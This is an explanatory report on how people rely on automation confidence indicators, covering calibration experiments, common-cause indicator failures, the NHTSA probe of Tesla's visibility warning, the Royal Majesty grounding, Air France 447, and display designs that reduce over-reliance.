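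Experiments with advisers measure whether people believe a false confidence figure. Complacency toward an indicator depends on that belief, but the experiments can't show how far it would lead a supervisor to stop watching. This is because a person deciding whether a photograph shows Chicago has the photograph in front of them whatever the percentage is, while a driver who trusts a display may never see a stopped lorry.

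### Ten answers marked 70%

Suppose an adviser gives ten answers, each with a confidence score of 70%. If seven are right, the scores are calibrated. If only five are right, they are overconfident, and if nine are right, they are underconfident.

An adviser's average confidence can also match its accuracy when its individual scores are wrong. Suppose it marks five answers 60% and five 80%, and gets seven right, so that its average confidence and its accuracy are both 70%. If three of the 60% answers and four of the 80% answers are right, the individual scores are accurate too. But if all five of the 60% answers and only two of the 80% answers are right, anyone who gives more weight to the higher scores will do worse than someone who ignores the scores.

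A common measure called expected calibration error catches this. It sorts the answers into bands by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps:

error = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |*a*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ|

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in band *i*, *N* is the total number of answers, *a*ᵢ is the share of answers in the band that are right, and *c*ᵢ is the band's average stated confidence. In the reversed example, the gap is 40 points in both bands, so the error is 40 points.

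Perfect calibration is not enough to make a confidence indicator useful. An adviser that marks every answer 70% and is right 70% of the time has no calibration error, but people can't use its scores to tell which answers are wrong.

### A false figure that most people accepted

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people recruited online whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Without help, people got about 65% right. In the experiment, participants chose a city, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The confidence appeared as a percentage with a pointer on a coloured bar.

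The "AI" was a fixed script that was right on 70% of the photographs for every participant. Only its stated confidence differed between groups, averaging 60% for one group of 42 people, 70% for another and 80% for a third. Individual scores varied by up to 15 points either side of the average. Li and colleagues called these advisers unconfident, well calibrated and overconfident, judging calibration only by the average.

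Participants practised on ten photographs without learning which answers were right. They then rated their trust in the adviser and said whether its confidence was too low, about right or too high. After that they judged 30 more photographs, again without feedback.

Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident adviser (26%) recognised that it was overconfident, and 12 of the 42 with the unconfident adviser (29%) recognised that it was unconfident. Most of the others thought their adviser's confidence was about right. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the scores, the suggestions or the AI as a whole.

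However, participants would have found the error very hard to recognise. They could compare the AI's answers only with their own uncertain ones, and since all three advisers were equally accurate, they could not tell from this which one was overstating its confidence. The ranges of confidence scores also overlapped, so a photograph marked 70% could have come from any of the three.

Feedback on ten photographs would hardly have helped. An adviser that is right 80% of the time will get seven or fewer right in about a third of samples of ten. A person would need to know the right answer in roughly 140 cases to have a four-in-five chance of telling 70% accuracy from 80%. The 26% figure is therefore weak evidence of how observant people are. It shows that most people assume a confidence score is accurate when they have no evidence either way. Drivers who have few chances to learn an indicator's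 miss rate might do the same.

The false scores affected decisions. Li and colleagues found that participants switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong, which they call misuse, at a rate of 41% with the overconfident adviser and 28% with the well-calibrated one. These are most likely percentages of the nine photographs the AI got wrong, because 41% of all 30 photographs would be more than nine. That would mean participants switched to about 3.7 wrong answers with the overconfident adviser and 2.5 with the well-calibrated one.

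The overconfident scores did not lead people to accept more of the good advice. Participants in both groups switched to about 27% of the correct suggestions, compared with 17% for participants with the unconfident adviser. The 27% figure looks low partly because it seems to include photographs on which participants already agreed with the AI.

All three advisers still improved people's answers. Accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points from the first to the final decision with the well-calibrated adviser, by 7.2 points with the overconfident one and by 6.5 with the unconfident one. Starting from about 65%, the well-calibrated group would have ended near 77%, better than the AI alone, and the overconfident group near 72%. Overstating confidence by ten points therefore removed around two-fifths of the benefit of the advice.

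### What happened when people knew the figure was wrong

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people which kind of adviser they had. Participants had to stay on the page explaining this for at least ten seconds and tick a box to confirm they understood. They also learned whether each practice answer was right and, at the end of practice, how accurate they and the AI had been. As before, they got no feedback on the 30 photographs that followed.

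This time, 74% of people with the overconfident adviser and 76% of those with the unconfident one described it correctly. About a quarter gave a different answer from the one they had read a few minutes earlier. The table compares the two experiments.

| | Switched to wrong suggestions | Switched to correct suggestions | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, not told | 41% | 27% | 7.2 points |
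| Overconfident, told | 32% | 20% | 8.0 points |
| Well calibrated, not told | 28% | 27% | 11.9 points |
| Well calibrated, told | 29% | 27% | 12.5 points |
| Unconfident, not told | 30% | 17% | 6.5 points |
| Unconfident, told | 32% | 20% | 7.0 points |

People who knew that their adviser was overconfident followed less of its advice, both wrong and correct, although they could in principle have subtracted ten points from every score and used the rest of the information. Their gain in accuracy was not significantly larger than before and remained well below that of the group with a well-calibrated adviser.

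They also came to doubt the AI's answers, even though the answers were as accurate as before. On a seven-point scale, trust in the overconfident adviser's suggestions was 5.2 in the first experiment and 4.4 in the second. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge a machine somewhat as they would a colleague, and lose trust in one who seems arrogant.

The wording of the warning may also have contributed. Its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was ten. Someone who took 20 points off an 80% score would expect the AI to be right 60% of the time, which is worse than most people did unaided, and would have good reason to ignore its advice. But the wording can't be the whole explanation. The warning about the unconfident adviser exaggerated the gap in the same way, which should have made people more willing to take that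 adviser's advice, yet they took it hardly more often than before.

Participants received the warning and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which one changed their behaviour. The result suggests that telling supervisors that an indicator is overconfident may reduce misplaced trust without helping them decide when to trust it, because a general notice doesn't identify the individual cases in which the score is wrong.

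### Showing the same uncertainty in different ways

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, used a real AI system whose overconfidence was unintended. They trained a neural network to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. On the 15 images in the experiment, its raw confidence averaged 88%, but it classified 12 (80%) correctly. A standard correction lowered its average confidence to 80%. On a separate set of 50 images, the correction reduced the expected calibration error from 11 points to 6.

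Fifty people with no medical training judged the 15 images, first alone and then with the AI's suggestion. One group saw no confidence figure, a second saw the raw percentage, a third saw the corrected percentage, and a fourth saw the corrected figure as a frequency. For instance, the fourth group's display might show that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar cases benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

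Cao and colleagues counted how often people abandoned a correct answer for a wrong suggestion. The table gives the results.

| What people saw | Switched to the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| No confidence | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Corrected percentage | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Corrected frequency | 12 of 21 (57%) |

None of the three ways of showing confidence stopped people from following wrong advice, and none did significantly better than showing nothing. The counts are small and all come from three images, so the differences between the rows mean little. The study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from one of the formats.

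With the frequency format, people were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when its confidence was high, whereas with either percentage their switching was not clearly related to the score. But following the score more closely protects people only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. The network classified one melanoma as benign with 94% raw confidence, although 86% of participants had initially recognised it as cancer. In this case, people who followed the scores would have had more reason than others to abandon the right answer.

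A person who switches to an AI's wrong answer has not necessarily trusted the AI too much. Participants were right 53% of the time on their own and 67% after seeing the AI's suggestions, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have made all three of the AI's mistakes and still scored 13 percentage points above the average participant. On the whole, participants relied on the AI too little, even though they accepted some of its wrong suggestions. Moray's point that complacency can be judged only against a standard also applies to relying on advice.

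### Confidence labels redirect scrutiny

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students a much longer task. The students chose between two uncrewed vehicles on each of 200 missions, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily each vehicle could be detected. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw the adviser's stated confidence, which was either "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

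Across all the missions, the labels made no difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust. The students did respond to them, however. When the adviser was labelled only somewhat confident, the students took longer to decide and rejected more of its advice, both wrong and correct. When it was labelled highly confident, they decided faster and accepted more of its wrong advice. The gains on one set of missions seem to have offset the losses on the other.

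Decision times are the closest these studies come to measuring how much people watch. They suggest that a high confidence label leads people to examine a case less closely, even when everything they need is on the screen. The students with labels were no faster overall than those without, so the labels seem to have shifted scrutiny from the high-confidence missions to the others without reducing the total. This fits the second of the four claims, that the indicator's state determines when people watch, better than the first, that people watch less overall.

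Accuracy did improve when students could see how the adviser had reached its recommendation, including the conditions it had considered and their likely effects. They also decided faster. Unlike a confidence label, this information gave them something to check the advice against.

Earlier experiments were also inconclusive. In *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, Price (2012) had participants choose a prescription drug plan. Some saw a display of an adviser's confidence, including one that used facial expressions, but their trust and performance were no different from those of people who had no display. Price doubted whether participants were using the confidence information at all.

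Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, found that people interpreted the same confidence score differently depending on what they believed about the aid that produced it. Forty-one students looked for a hidden target in simulated radar images. For each image, an aid reported 25%, 50% or 75% confidence that a target was present. These scores were calibrated, since a target was present in that share of the images given each score. Some students read that the aid was highly advanced, and others that it was obsolete.

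When the images were poor and the score was 75%, students with the "advanced" aid reported a target in an average of 20.3 of 24 trials, compared with 17.8 for those with the "obsolete" one. At 50%, the averages were 15.7 and 12.8. The scores were equally good in both groups, and the students learned after every trial whether they had been right, so describing the aid as advanced or obsolete must have caused much of the difference. Likewise, a car buyer who has heard that a maker's technology is the best available may trust its confidence display more than its accuracy justifies.

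Spain and Bliss also found that students more often reported targets that weren't there as the aid's confidence rose. With poor images, students reported a target in 81% of the trials without one when the score was 75%, compared with 57% when they had no aid. Spain and Bliss compare this to automation bias, the habit of using an automated cue in place of one's own judgement. Some increase was sensible, however, because if a score of 75% is calibrated and the image is hard to read, a person who always reports a target will be right in three trials out of four, even though they will be wrong in every trial without a target.

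### Diabetes meals and an icing display

There is also evidence that confidence scores help. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered 20 questions about planning meals for someone with diabetes. They answered each question alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time with one of six kinds of support. The 18 people who were shown both the AI's confidence and their own became significantly more accurate and engaged more with the decision.

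In the same data, when the AI was wrong, people who had first answered correctly changed to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When the AI was right, people who had first answered wrongly corrected themselves in 200 of 481 cases (42%). They were thus about as likely to follow the AI when it was wrong as when it was right. A good confidence score could help people tell the two situations apart, but Chen and colleagues compared kinds of support and did not test what happens when the score is wrong. Participants also answered every question three times, so some of the gain may have come from thinking again.

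The best-known success is an aviation experiment reported in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006). Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of them knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others had a display showing its current confidence.

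Pilots with the display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working. This suggests that they were still checking the advice against the aircraft's behavior, as a supervisor should.

The experiment is good evidence that an informative display helps pilots, but its published summary mentions no approach on which the display showed high confidence and the advice was wrong. The summary therefore doesn't show how pilots would cope with such an error. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, many pilots simply disagreed with all low-confidence advice, even when it was right. Pilots who do this might also accept high-confidence advice automatically.

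### When only the doubtful cases get checked

Participants in these experiments had to look at every case, and in those by Li, Cao and Chen they also had to answer before seeing any advice. People who use AI at work often do neither. A company that processes 1,000 invoices a day with AI might have its staff check only those with a confidence below 90%. For these staff, the score works like a takeover request, and if it is falsely high, they never open the invoice.

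Suppose that 800 of the invoices are above the threshold, with an average confidence of 95%. If the scores are calibrated, 40 of those invoices contain an error. If the true accuracy is 85%, 120 do. The staff would see nothing unusual in either case, because the extra errors are in invoices they don't open. The ten-point exaggeration that reduced the benefit Li's participants got from good advice would triple the number of unseen errors here.

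Many chatbots and other language models express confidence in words, but Li and colleagues tested only percentages and say that verbal confidence needs its own study. Verbal confidence is probably harder for users to check against results, because a phrase like "I'm fairly sure" has no agreed success rate.

A language model can also decline to answer when it lacks the information, which makes the presence of an answer a kind of indicator. If the model sometimes declines, users may reasonably conclude that the answers it does give are correct. Declining corresponds to a warning, and giving a wrong answer instead of declining corresponds to a miss.

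If a model guesses wrongly on 60% of the questions it cannot answer correctly and declines the other 40%, its miss rate is 60%.

The share of a model's answers that are wrong depends on how hard the user's questions are. If the model can answer 90 out of 100 correctly, it will guess wrongly on 6 of the remaining 10 and decline 4, so about 6% of the answers it gives will be wrong. If it can answer only 60, it will guess wrongly on 24 and decline 16, so about 29% of its answers will be wrong. The user with the harder questions sees four times as many refusals, which could make the model seem cautious even though its answers are wrong more often.

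## Why indicators miss dangerous failures, and accidents in which they did

An indicator's misses tend to cluster rather than occur at random, because the conditions that cause the automation to fail often cause the indicator to fail too. The two may share a sensor or a model, the designers may not have planned for those conditions, or they may have set the warning threshold high to avoid false alarms. An indicator that misses 5% of failures overall may therefore miss a larger share in fog than in sunshine.

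### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables both the automation and the indicator that should report on it. For example, a car might use the same cameras to steer and to judge visibility. If low sun shines into the lens, the steering software may lose track of the vehicle ahead, and the warning software may miss the problem because it relies on the same washed-out image.

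The warning still has some use, because a washed-out picture has recognisable features that software can look for, such as low contrast and a large white patch. A condition that hides an object without spoiling the rest of the picture is harder to detect. Thin dust might hide a grey lorry 150 metres ahead but leave the nearby lane markings sharp, so the picture would look much like one of an empty road.

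Sharing a model causes a similar problem even when the cameras work perfectly. Object-detection software typically gives each object it detects a confidence score. If it detects a lorry with 55% confidence, an indicator can show the driver that uncertainty. But if it misses the lorry, the lorry has no score. The scores for the lane markings and the crash barrier may still be high, in which case an indicator that summarises them will read normal.

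A simple formula, adapted from reliability engineering, gives the effect on the miss rate. Let *β* be the share of the automation's failures whose cause also disables the indicator, and let *q* be the indicator's miss rate for all the other failures. The overall miss rate is

*m* = *β* + (1 − *β*)*q*.

If *β* is 10% and *q* is 1%, the indicator misses 10.9% of failures. Halving *q* lowers this only to about 10.5%, and even with *q* at zero the indicator would miss 10%. Engineers can easily overlook this problem in testing. If they introduced faults into the steering software alone, they would measure *q* and report a miss rate of 1%.

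### Conditions the designers did not plan for

Some indicators check a list of conditions, such as whether the lane markings are visible and the lens is clean. If the designers did not think of airborne dust, a dusty road can pass every check.

Other indicators learn from examples, and they can be confident about things unlike anything in their training data. Suppose that a network judges whether the road ahead is clear by turning each image into a score *z* and then into a confidence:

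confidence = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A score of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, and a score of 4 gives 98%. Suppose also that in the training images, an even grey surface ahead usually meant an empty road, so the network gives evenness a high score. A thick cloud of dust may be more even than any road in those images, which would raise both the score and the network's confidence that the road is clear. The formula does not lower the confidence when an image is unfamiliar.

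Good calibration on familiar images doesn't prevent this. A company that has checked its network's calibration only on sunny motorways knows very little about how often the network will be right in a dust storm.

### Thresholds set to avoid false alarms

Even an indicator that detects signs of trouble may not report them. Suppose it scores every minute of driving, with higher scores for stronger signs that the automation is about to fail. The scores follow a bell curve that averages 0 when the automation can cope and 2 when it cannot, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The automation fails in one minute in 1,000, or about once every 17 hours. The table shows the results at three possible thresholds.

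| Warn if the score exceeds | Miss rate | False alarms per 1,000 minutes | False alarms for each correct warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 158 | 188 |
| 2 | 50% | 23 | 45 |
| 3 | 84% | 1.3 | 8.5 |

At the lowest threshold, the driver gets a false alarm about every six minutes, which few people would tolerate. At the highest, false alarms come about every 12 hours, which most owners would accept, but the indicator misses five out of six failures. The trade-off is so harsh because failures are rare, so even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct warnings. With a better detector, whose scores averaged 4 before a failure instead of 2, the highest threshold would miss only 16% of failures.

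Complaints from owners push designers towards a high warning threshold. An owner can complain about a chime on a clear day, but hardly anyone reports a missing warning unless there was an accident. Safety is also a reasonable argument for fewer warnings, since some drivers in Tijerina and colleagues' experiment responded later when nothing followed many of the notifications.

A high threshold also delays correct warnings. As a car drives into thickening fog, the score rises gradually, so it reaches 3 later than it reaches 1. At 70 mph, the car travels 31 metres during each second of delay, so a late enough warning amounts to a miss.

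### What an average miss rate hides

All three problems are likely to be worst in conditions where the automation itself is weakest. The following invented figures show how an average can hide this.

| | Clear conditions | Glare, fog or dust | All driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours driven | 97,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| Failures of the automation | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Failures the indicator misses | 18 | 40 | 58 |
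| Miss rate | 2% | 40% | 5.8% |

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that its indicator catches 94% of failures, even though 69% of the misses occur in the 3% of driving done in poor visibility. Per hour, a driver in glare, fog or dust is about 72 times as likely as one in good visibility to meet a failure that the indicator does not flag.

The overall record can improve while the risk in fog gets worse. Suppose, as in the earlier break-even calculation, that drivers catch 80% of failures without an indicator, and that with an indicator they catch 98% of flagged failures and no others. The indicator then cuts the total number of uncaught failures from 200 to 77, but raises the number in poor visibility from 20 to 41. If an uncaught failure in poor visibility does about seven times as much harm as one in clear conditions, the added harm in poor visibility roughly cancels the benefit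 in clear conditions. That ratio is quite possible if the typical failure in sunshine is a drift over a lane marking and the typical failure in fog is a collision with a slower vehicle.

A test programme that mirrors ordinary driving may not reveal the difference. Of 100 test failures in the same proportions as the table, only ten would occur in poor visibility. Even if the indicator flagged all ten, its miss rate in those conditions could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

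### Tesla's visibility warning

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that relies entirely on cameras to detect what is on the road. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and developed a degradation detection system, software that should detect when the cameras' view is impaired and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes an investigation, covering about 3.2 million vehicles, into whether this software does so in time.

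NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes. It had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, by the time it upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis (EA26002) on 18 March 2026. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar environments, where the system either did not detect the problem or warned the driver too late. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

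The automation and its indicator therefore failed together, as they would if the failures had a common cause. FSD's dependence on cameras makes this explanation plausible, but NHTSA has not established it. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, NHTSA asks what each camera and sensor does and how the system identifies something that obscures the view. It also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Low sun does not affect radar's radio waves, and fog affects them far less than it affects a camera, so radar could provide a more independent check.

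NHTSA is also looking into unfamiliar conditions. In its letter, it asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the data Tesla used to train and test two versions of the software. NHTSA describes these conditions as relatively common, so Tesla almost certainly foresaw them, but they may still be scarce in the data. NHTSA also asks which kinds of reduced visibility the system cannot recognise at all, though Tesla can list only those it has discovered.

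NHTSA asks what confidence value triggers each alert, and what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause. It also asks whether these changes made the system miss more real cases. It wants counts of correct detections, false alarms and misses, which would make it possible to calculate a miss rate. The questions do not show that Tesla set the threshold too high.

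To find out why warnings came late, investigators ask how long each step takes. The system has to recognise that something is obscuring the view, decide whether to stay on, and then alert the driver. If it switches off, more time passes between the alert and when the driver has to take over. A system could therefore detect fog correctly and still leave the driver too little time.

Drivers can also miss a warning that the system does issue. In 2024, according to the letter, an update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Without the chime, drivers can notice the alert only if they look at the screen, and Gerber and colleagues' participants seem to have mostly ignored silent bars. NHTSA asks Tesla why it made the change and whether it studied the effect on drivers. The documents do not connect the change with any particular crash, and the fatal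 crash, in November 2023, happened before it.

Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla concluded from its analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had had it. Tesla does not suggest that the update would have made a difference in the other six. NHTSA is concerned about both the original system and the updated one.

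Tesla has also said that a new way of processing camera data, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the loss of performance in glare. If so, FSD would fail less often in low sun, and the warning would have fewer failures to detect there. The claim does not cover fog or dust. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed its update or which vehicles had it.

The nine crashes show that the warning sometimes fails when a driver badly needs it, but not how often. When an indicator works, there is usually no crash to investigate because the driver takes over. Nine missed warnings could come from a system that missed nine dangerous situations out of ten or nine out of 100,000. NHTSA also believes that crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA planned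 to analyse six more recent incidents.

### What the Tesla drivers may have been relying on

In the July letter, NHTSA writes that the drivers "may have been unaware" either that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for stepping in. A driver who knew the rules but expected a warning in bad visibility could have been complacent toward the indicator, but one who thought the car was responsible might have behaved the same way even if it had no visibility warning.

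Tesla's publicity could have encouraged the second mistake. The letter quotes a company post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and a post by Elon Musk saying that it could operate in all conditions. NHTSA asks whether such statements are accurate and whether they imply that the system can do more than it can. A driver who believed them would have had little reason to think about the warning. In a separate message, Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, was concerned about a function that would suggest FSD to drivers who seemed drowsy, partly because it could encourage them to rely on the system too much.

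None of the published documents shows where the drivers were looking. Some may have been watching the road and seen no better than the cameras, since glare and fog impair human eyesight too. In that case the same conditions would have affected the automation, the indicator and the supervisor. But people usually know when they can't see, and an attentive driver could have slowed down. NHTSA has asked for video, vehicle data and a record of the alerts in each crash, including the time between the last visibility alert and the impact. Those records could show whether a driver ignored a warning or never received one, but not why a driver had looked away.

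Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those about individual crashes, alert thresholds and efforts to reduce false detections (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The upgrade to an engineering analysis could give NHTSA grounds to seek a recall, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026). The documents contain no finding of a defect, and as of early December 2026 neither a recall nor the closure of the case appears to have been made public.

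### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket, Massachusetts, on 10 June 1995, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it to be. Nobody was hurt. Investigators found that the officers had relied on a faulty indicator. The NTSB's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the error to an aerial cable that came loose soon after the ship left Bermuda for Boston.

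The ship's GPS receiver could no longer pick up satellites, so it switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the last known position, heading and speed. This method ignores wind and current, which pushed the ship off course. The error grew by roughly half a mile an hour for about 34 hours.

The receiver did report the signal failure with a brief alarm, and it showed the letters "DR", for dead reckoning, on its small screen for the rest of the voyage. But the autopilot, a separate device, kept using the receiver's estimates as if they were satellite positions and gave no warning on its own console.

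The autopilot had a position-fix alarm that should have caught such errors. It kept its own dead-reckoned position and sounded the alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. This comparison was a useful check while the receiver had a satellite signal. Once the receiver was also dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed measurements. They therefore contained almost the same error, so the difference between them stayed close to zero however far the ship drifted.

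This was a common-cause failure, although every part of the alarm was working. The loose cable removed both the accurate position and the independent information that the alarm needed. The autopilot's designers had not allowed for a receiver that kept sending plausible positions after losing its signal. A depth alarm did not depend on GPS and might still have warned the crew, but investigators found it set to zero metres. That setting prevents constant alarms in harbour but makes the device useless at sea.

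The officers had other ways to discover the error. They plotted the ship's position every hour, but used the position from the GPS receiver. A second receiver, which used radio signals from stations on land, had the correct position, but they treated it as a backup and did not regularly compare the two. When one officer saw a buoy on the radar about where he expected one, he assumed it was the right buoy. Later, lookouts reported lights and discoloured water that did not fit the planned route, but the officer on watch did not change course.

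The NTSB concluded that the officers probably did not know the limitation of the position-fix alarm, but should not have relied on it alone to warn them of GPS problems. Such reliance is very close to complacency toward an indicator. The NTSB named the officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge system as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, deficiencies in the system's design and the watch officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course.

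The officers also trusted the GPS itself, so the alarm alone does not explain the grounding. Without the alarm, they might have compared the two receivers more often, or they might have gone on plotting the same wrong positions. The case still shows that trained professionals can rely on an alarm for more than a day without knowing that one common fault makes it useless.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected when their readings became inconsistent. One of the two co-pilots in the cockpit then repeatedly pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost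 speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up.

A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still deep in the stall. The warning depended on vanes that measure the angle of the airflow. The vanes need moving air to line up properly, so the aircraft's computers rejected their readings whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. By then, ice was no longer the problem. The stall itself had switched off the warning, because the aircraft was meeting the air at such a steep angle that the speed probes read far too low.

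A rule meant to guard against bad data therefore silenced the alarm in an extreme situation that its designers had not adequately provided for. The rule also brought the alarm back when the pilot lowered the nose, which is how to recover from a stall, because the measured speed then rose above 60 knots. A pilot guided by the alarm might have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

The pilots did not respond to the stall warning while it was sounding correctly, and neither of them mentioned it. The BEA suggested several reasons, including little training in high-altitude stalls and brief earlier warnings that the pilots might have dismissed as spurious. In the terms used for alarms, this was a failure of compliance, not of reliance, and the BEA did not find that the crew had relied on the warning's silence. The captain had been resting and returned only seconds before the warning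 stopped, so he had much less chance to hear it.

The stall warning reported the state of the aircraft, and the pilots were already flying by hand, so it was not a competence indicator in the usual sense. The autopilot had alerted them when it disconnected. But the BEA thought the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to move the controls, may have led the crew to believe that what they were doing was right. It disappeared and reappeared several times during the emergency, and at times it indicated that they should raise the nose.

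## Ways to reduce dependence on the indicator

Designers can limit the harm from missed warnings by making misses rarer or by helping supervisors notice trouble without a warning. One way to do the second is to display how close the automation is to its limits, so that drivers can judge for themselves when to step in. The traffic map in the Toronto experiment partly did this, whereas interrupting a driver's film only prompts the driver to look up.

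### Showing the automation's limits

Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, tested a display of the cruise control's limits with 24 drivers in a simulator. The cruise control kept a gap of 1.5 seconds to the vehicle ahead but could brake at no more than 0.28g. Some drivers had a small dashboard screen showing a yellow shape that moved down as the gap shrank, grew taller as the time to collision fell, and grew wider as the car closed in faster. The shape was a triangle, like a give-way sign, but became a trapezoid when the vehicle ahead was pulling away. Fixed dashed lines marked the limits of the cruise control. Once the triangle spread past them, the system was already braking as hard as it could.

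In heavy traffic, the vehicle ahead repeatedly braked at 0.75g or more. Drivers without the display took longer to brake for more serious failures. Those with it braked sooner and after a similar delay each time, when the gap was still about 1.5 seconds. They had no collisions, compared with five among drivers without it. Drivers with the display also made nine of the eleven interventions that Seppelt and Lee classed as proactive responses to traffic, meaning that the driver took over before the hardest braking.

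The study's conditions suited the display. Seppelt and Lee told all the drivers to keep a 1.5-second gap and paid them a bonus for doing so, and one of the dashed lines marked roughly that gap. The cruise control could fail 44 times in a 20-minute drive, which gave drivers frequent reason to look at the screen. Their other task was to listen to descriptions of restaurants and answer questions aloud, which left their eyes free. Drivers with the display answered faster, which suggests it didn't overload them, but someone reading a phone might not see the triangle grow.

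The first experiment compared the display with no display. *Keeping the driver in the loop* (Seppelt and Lee, 2019) compared continuous feedback with separate warnings in 48 drivers. With continuous feedback, drivers relied on the cruise control more appropriately, understood it better and intervened proactively more often. Feedback that combined sound with a picture worked better than either alone.

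In rain, however, the 2006 display made no significant difference to braking. When the simulated radar lost the vehicle ahead, for up to 5.3 seconds at a time, the car sped up towards 55 mph. The display depended on the same radar, so it froze too, although its shape faded from yellow to grey as the rain grew heavier. By the end of the longest failures, a driver who did nothing would be only about 0.9 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, while the frozen shape still showed the earlier gap of around 1.5 seconds.

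Drivers mostly avoided the cruise control in heavy rain and braked for only 46 of these failures, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit. But Seppelt and Lee concluded that the fading colour had masked the freezing, which was the real sign that the radar had failed.

### A separate state for "cannot assess"

A frozen triangle looks much like one showing a steady gap. An indicator can prevent this confusion with a third state, separate from normal and warning, that means it has too little data to judge. It should read normal only while fresh measurements keep arriving and support that reading. If they stop, a timer can switch the display to "cannot assess" without waiting for the software to diagnose the fault. If a driver in the rain had left the cruise control on throughout, a one-second timer would have exposed 28 of the 44 radar failures. The other 16 lasted half a second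 each and had almost no effect on the gap.

EGNOS, a European system used in aircraft navigation, already does something similar. It corrects GPS positions and supplies data from which an aircraft's receiver calculates how large the remaining error might be. If the possible error is too large for the intended manoeuvre, the receiver treats the service as unavailable, even though the position may be good. This makes the service available less often but helps avoid false reassurance. The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) describes two days in October 2023 when solar and geomagnetic activity made the service unavailable in parts of Europe. It reports no case in which such disturbances caused a dangerous position error without a timely alert.

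A separate signal for invalid data would have helped on the Royal Majesty, where the autopilot kept using the receiver's estimates as if they were satellite positions. In the Air France accident, such a signal would have distinguished rejected data from a real recovery. The stall warning stopped when the computers rejected the data behind it, and it would have stopped in the same way if the aircraft had recovered.

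This state helps only when the software can tell that data are missing, so thin dust that leaves the images looking normal would not trigger it. People may also overlook the signal, as the officers of the Royal Majesty did with the "DR" on the receiver's small screen. A sound would make the change harder to miss, but if it went off in every rain shower, drivers would soon treat it as a false alarm.

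### Independent sensors and models

An indicator can catch failures that leave the data looking normal only if it has information that the automation does not use. A car that steers by camera could check for vehicles ahead with radar, which would reduce the risk of the same problem affecting both the steering and the check. Similarly, EGNOS uses ground stations to measure errors in GPS signals and other satellites to relay the results to aircraft, so a faulty GPS satellite does not disable the equipment that should detect the fault.

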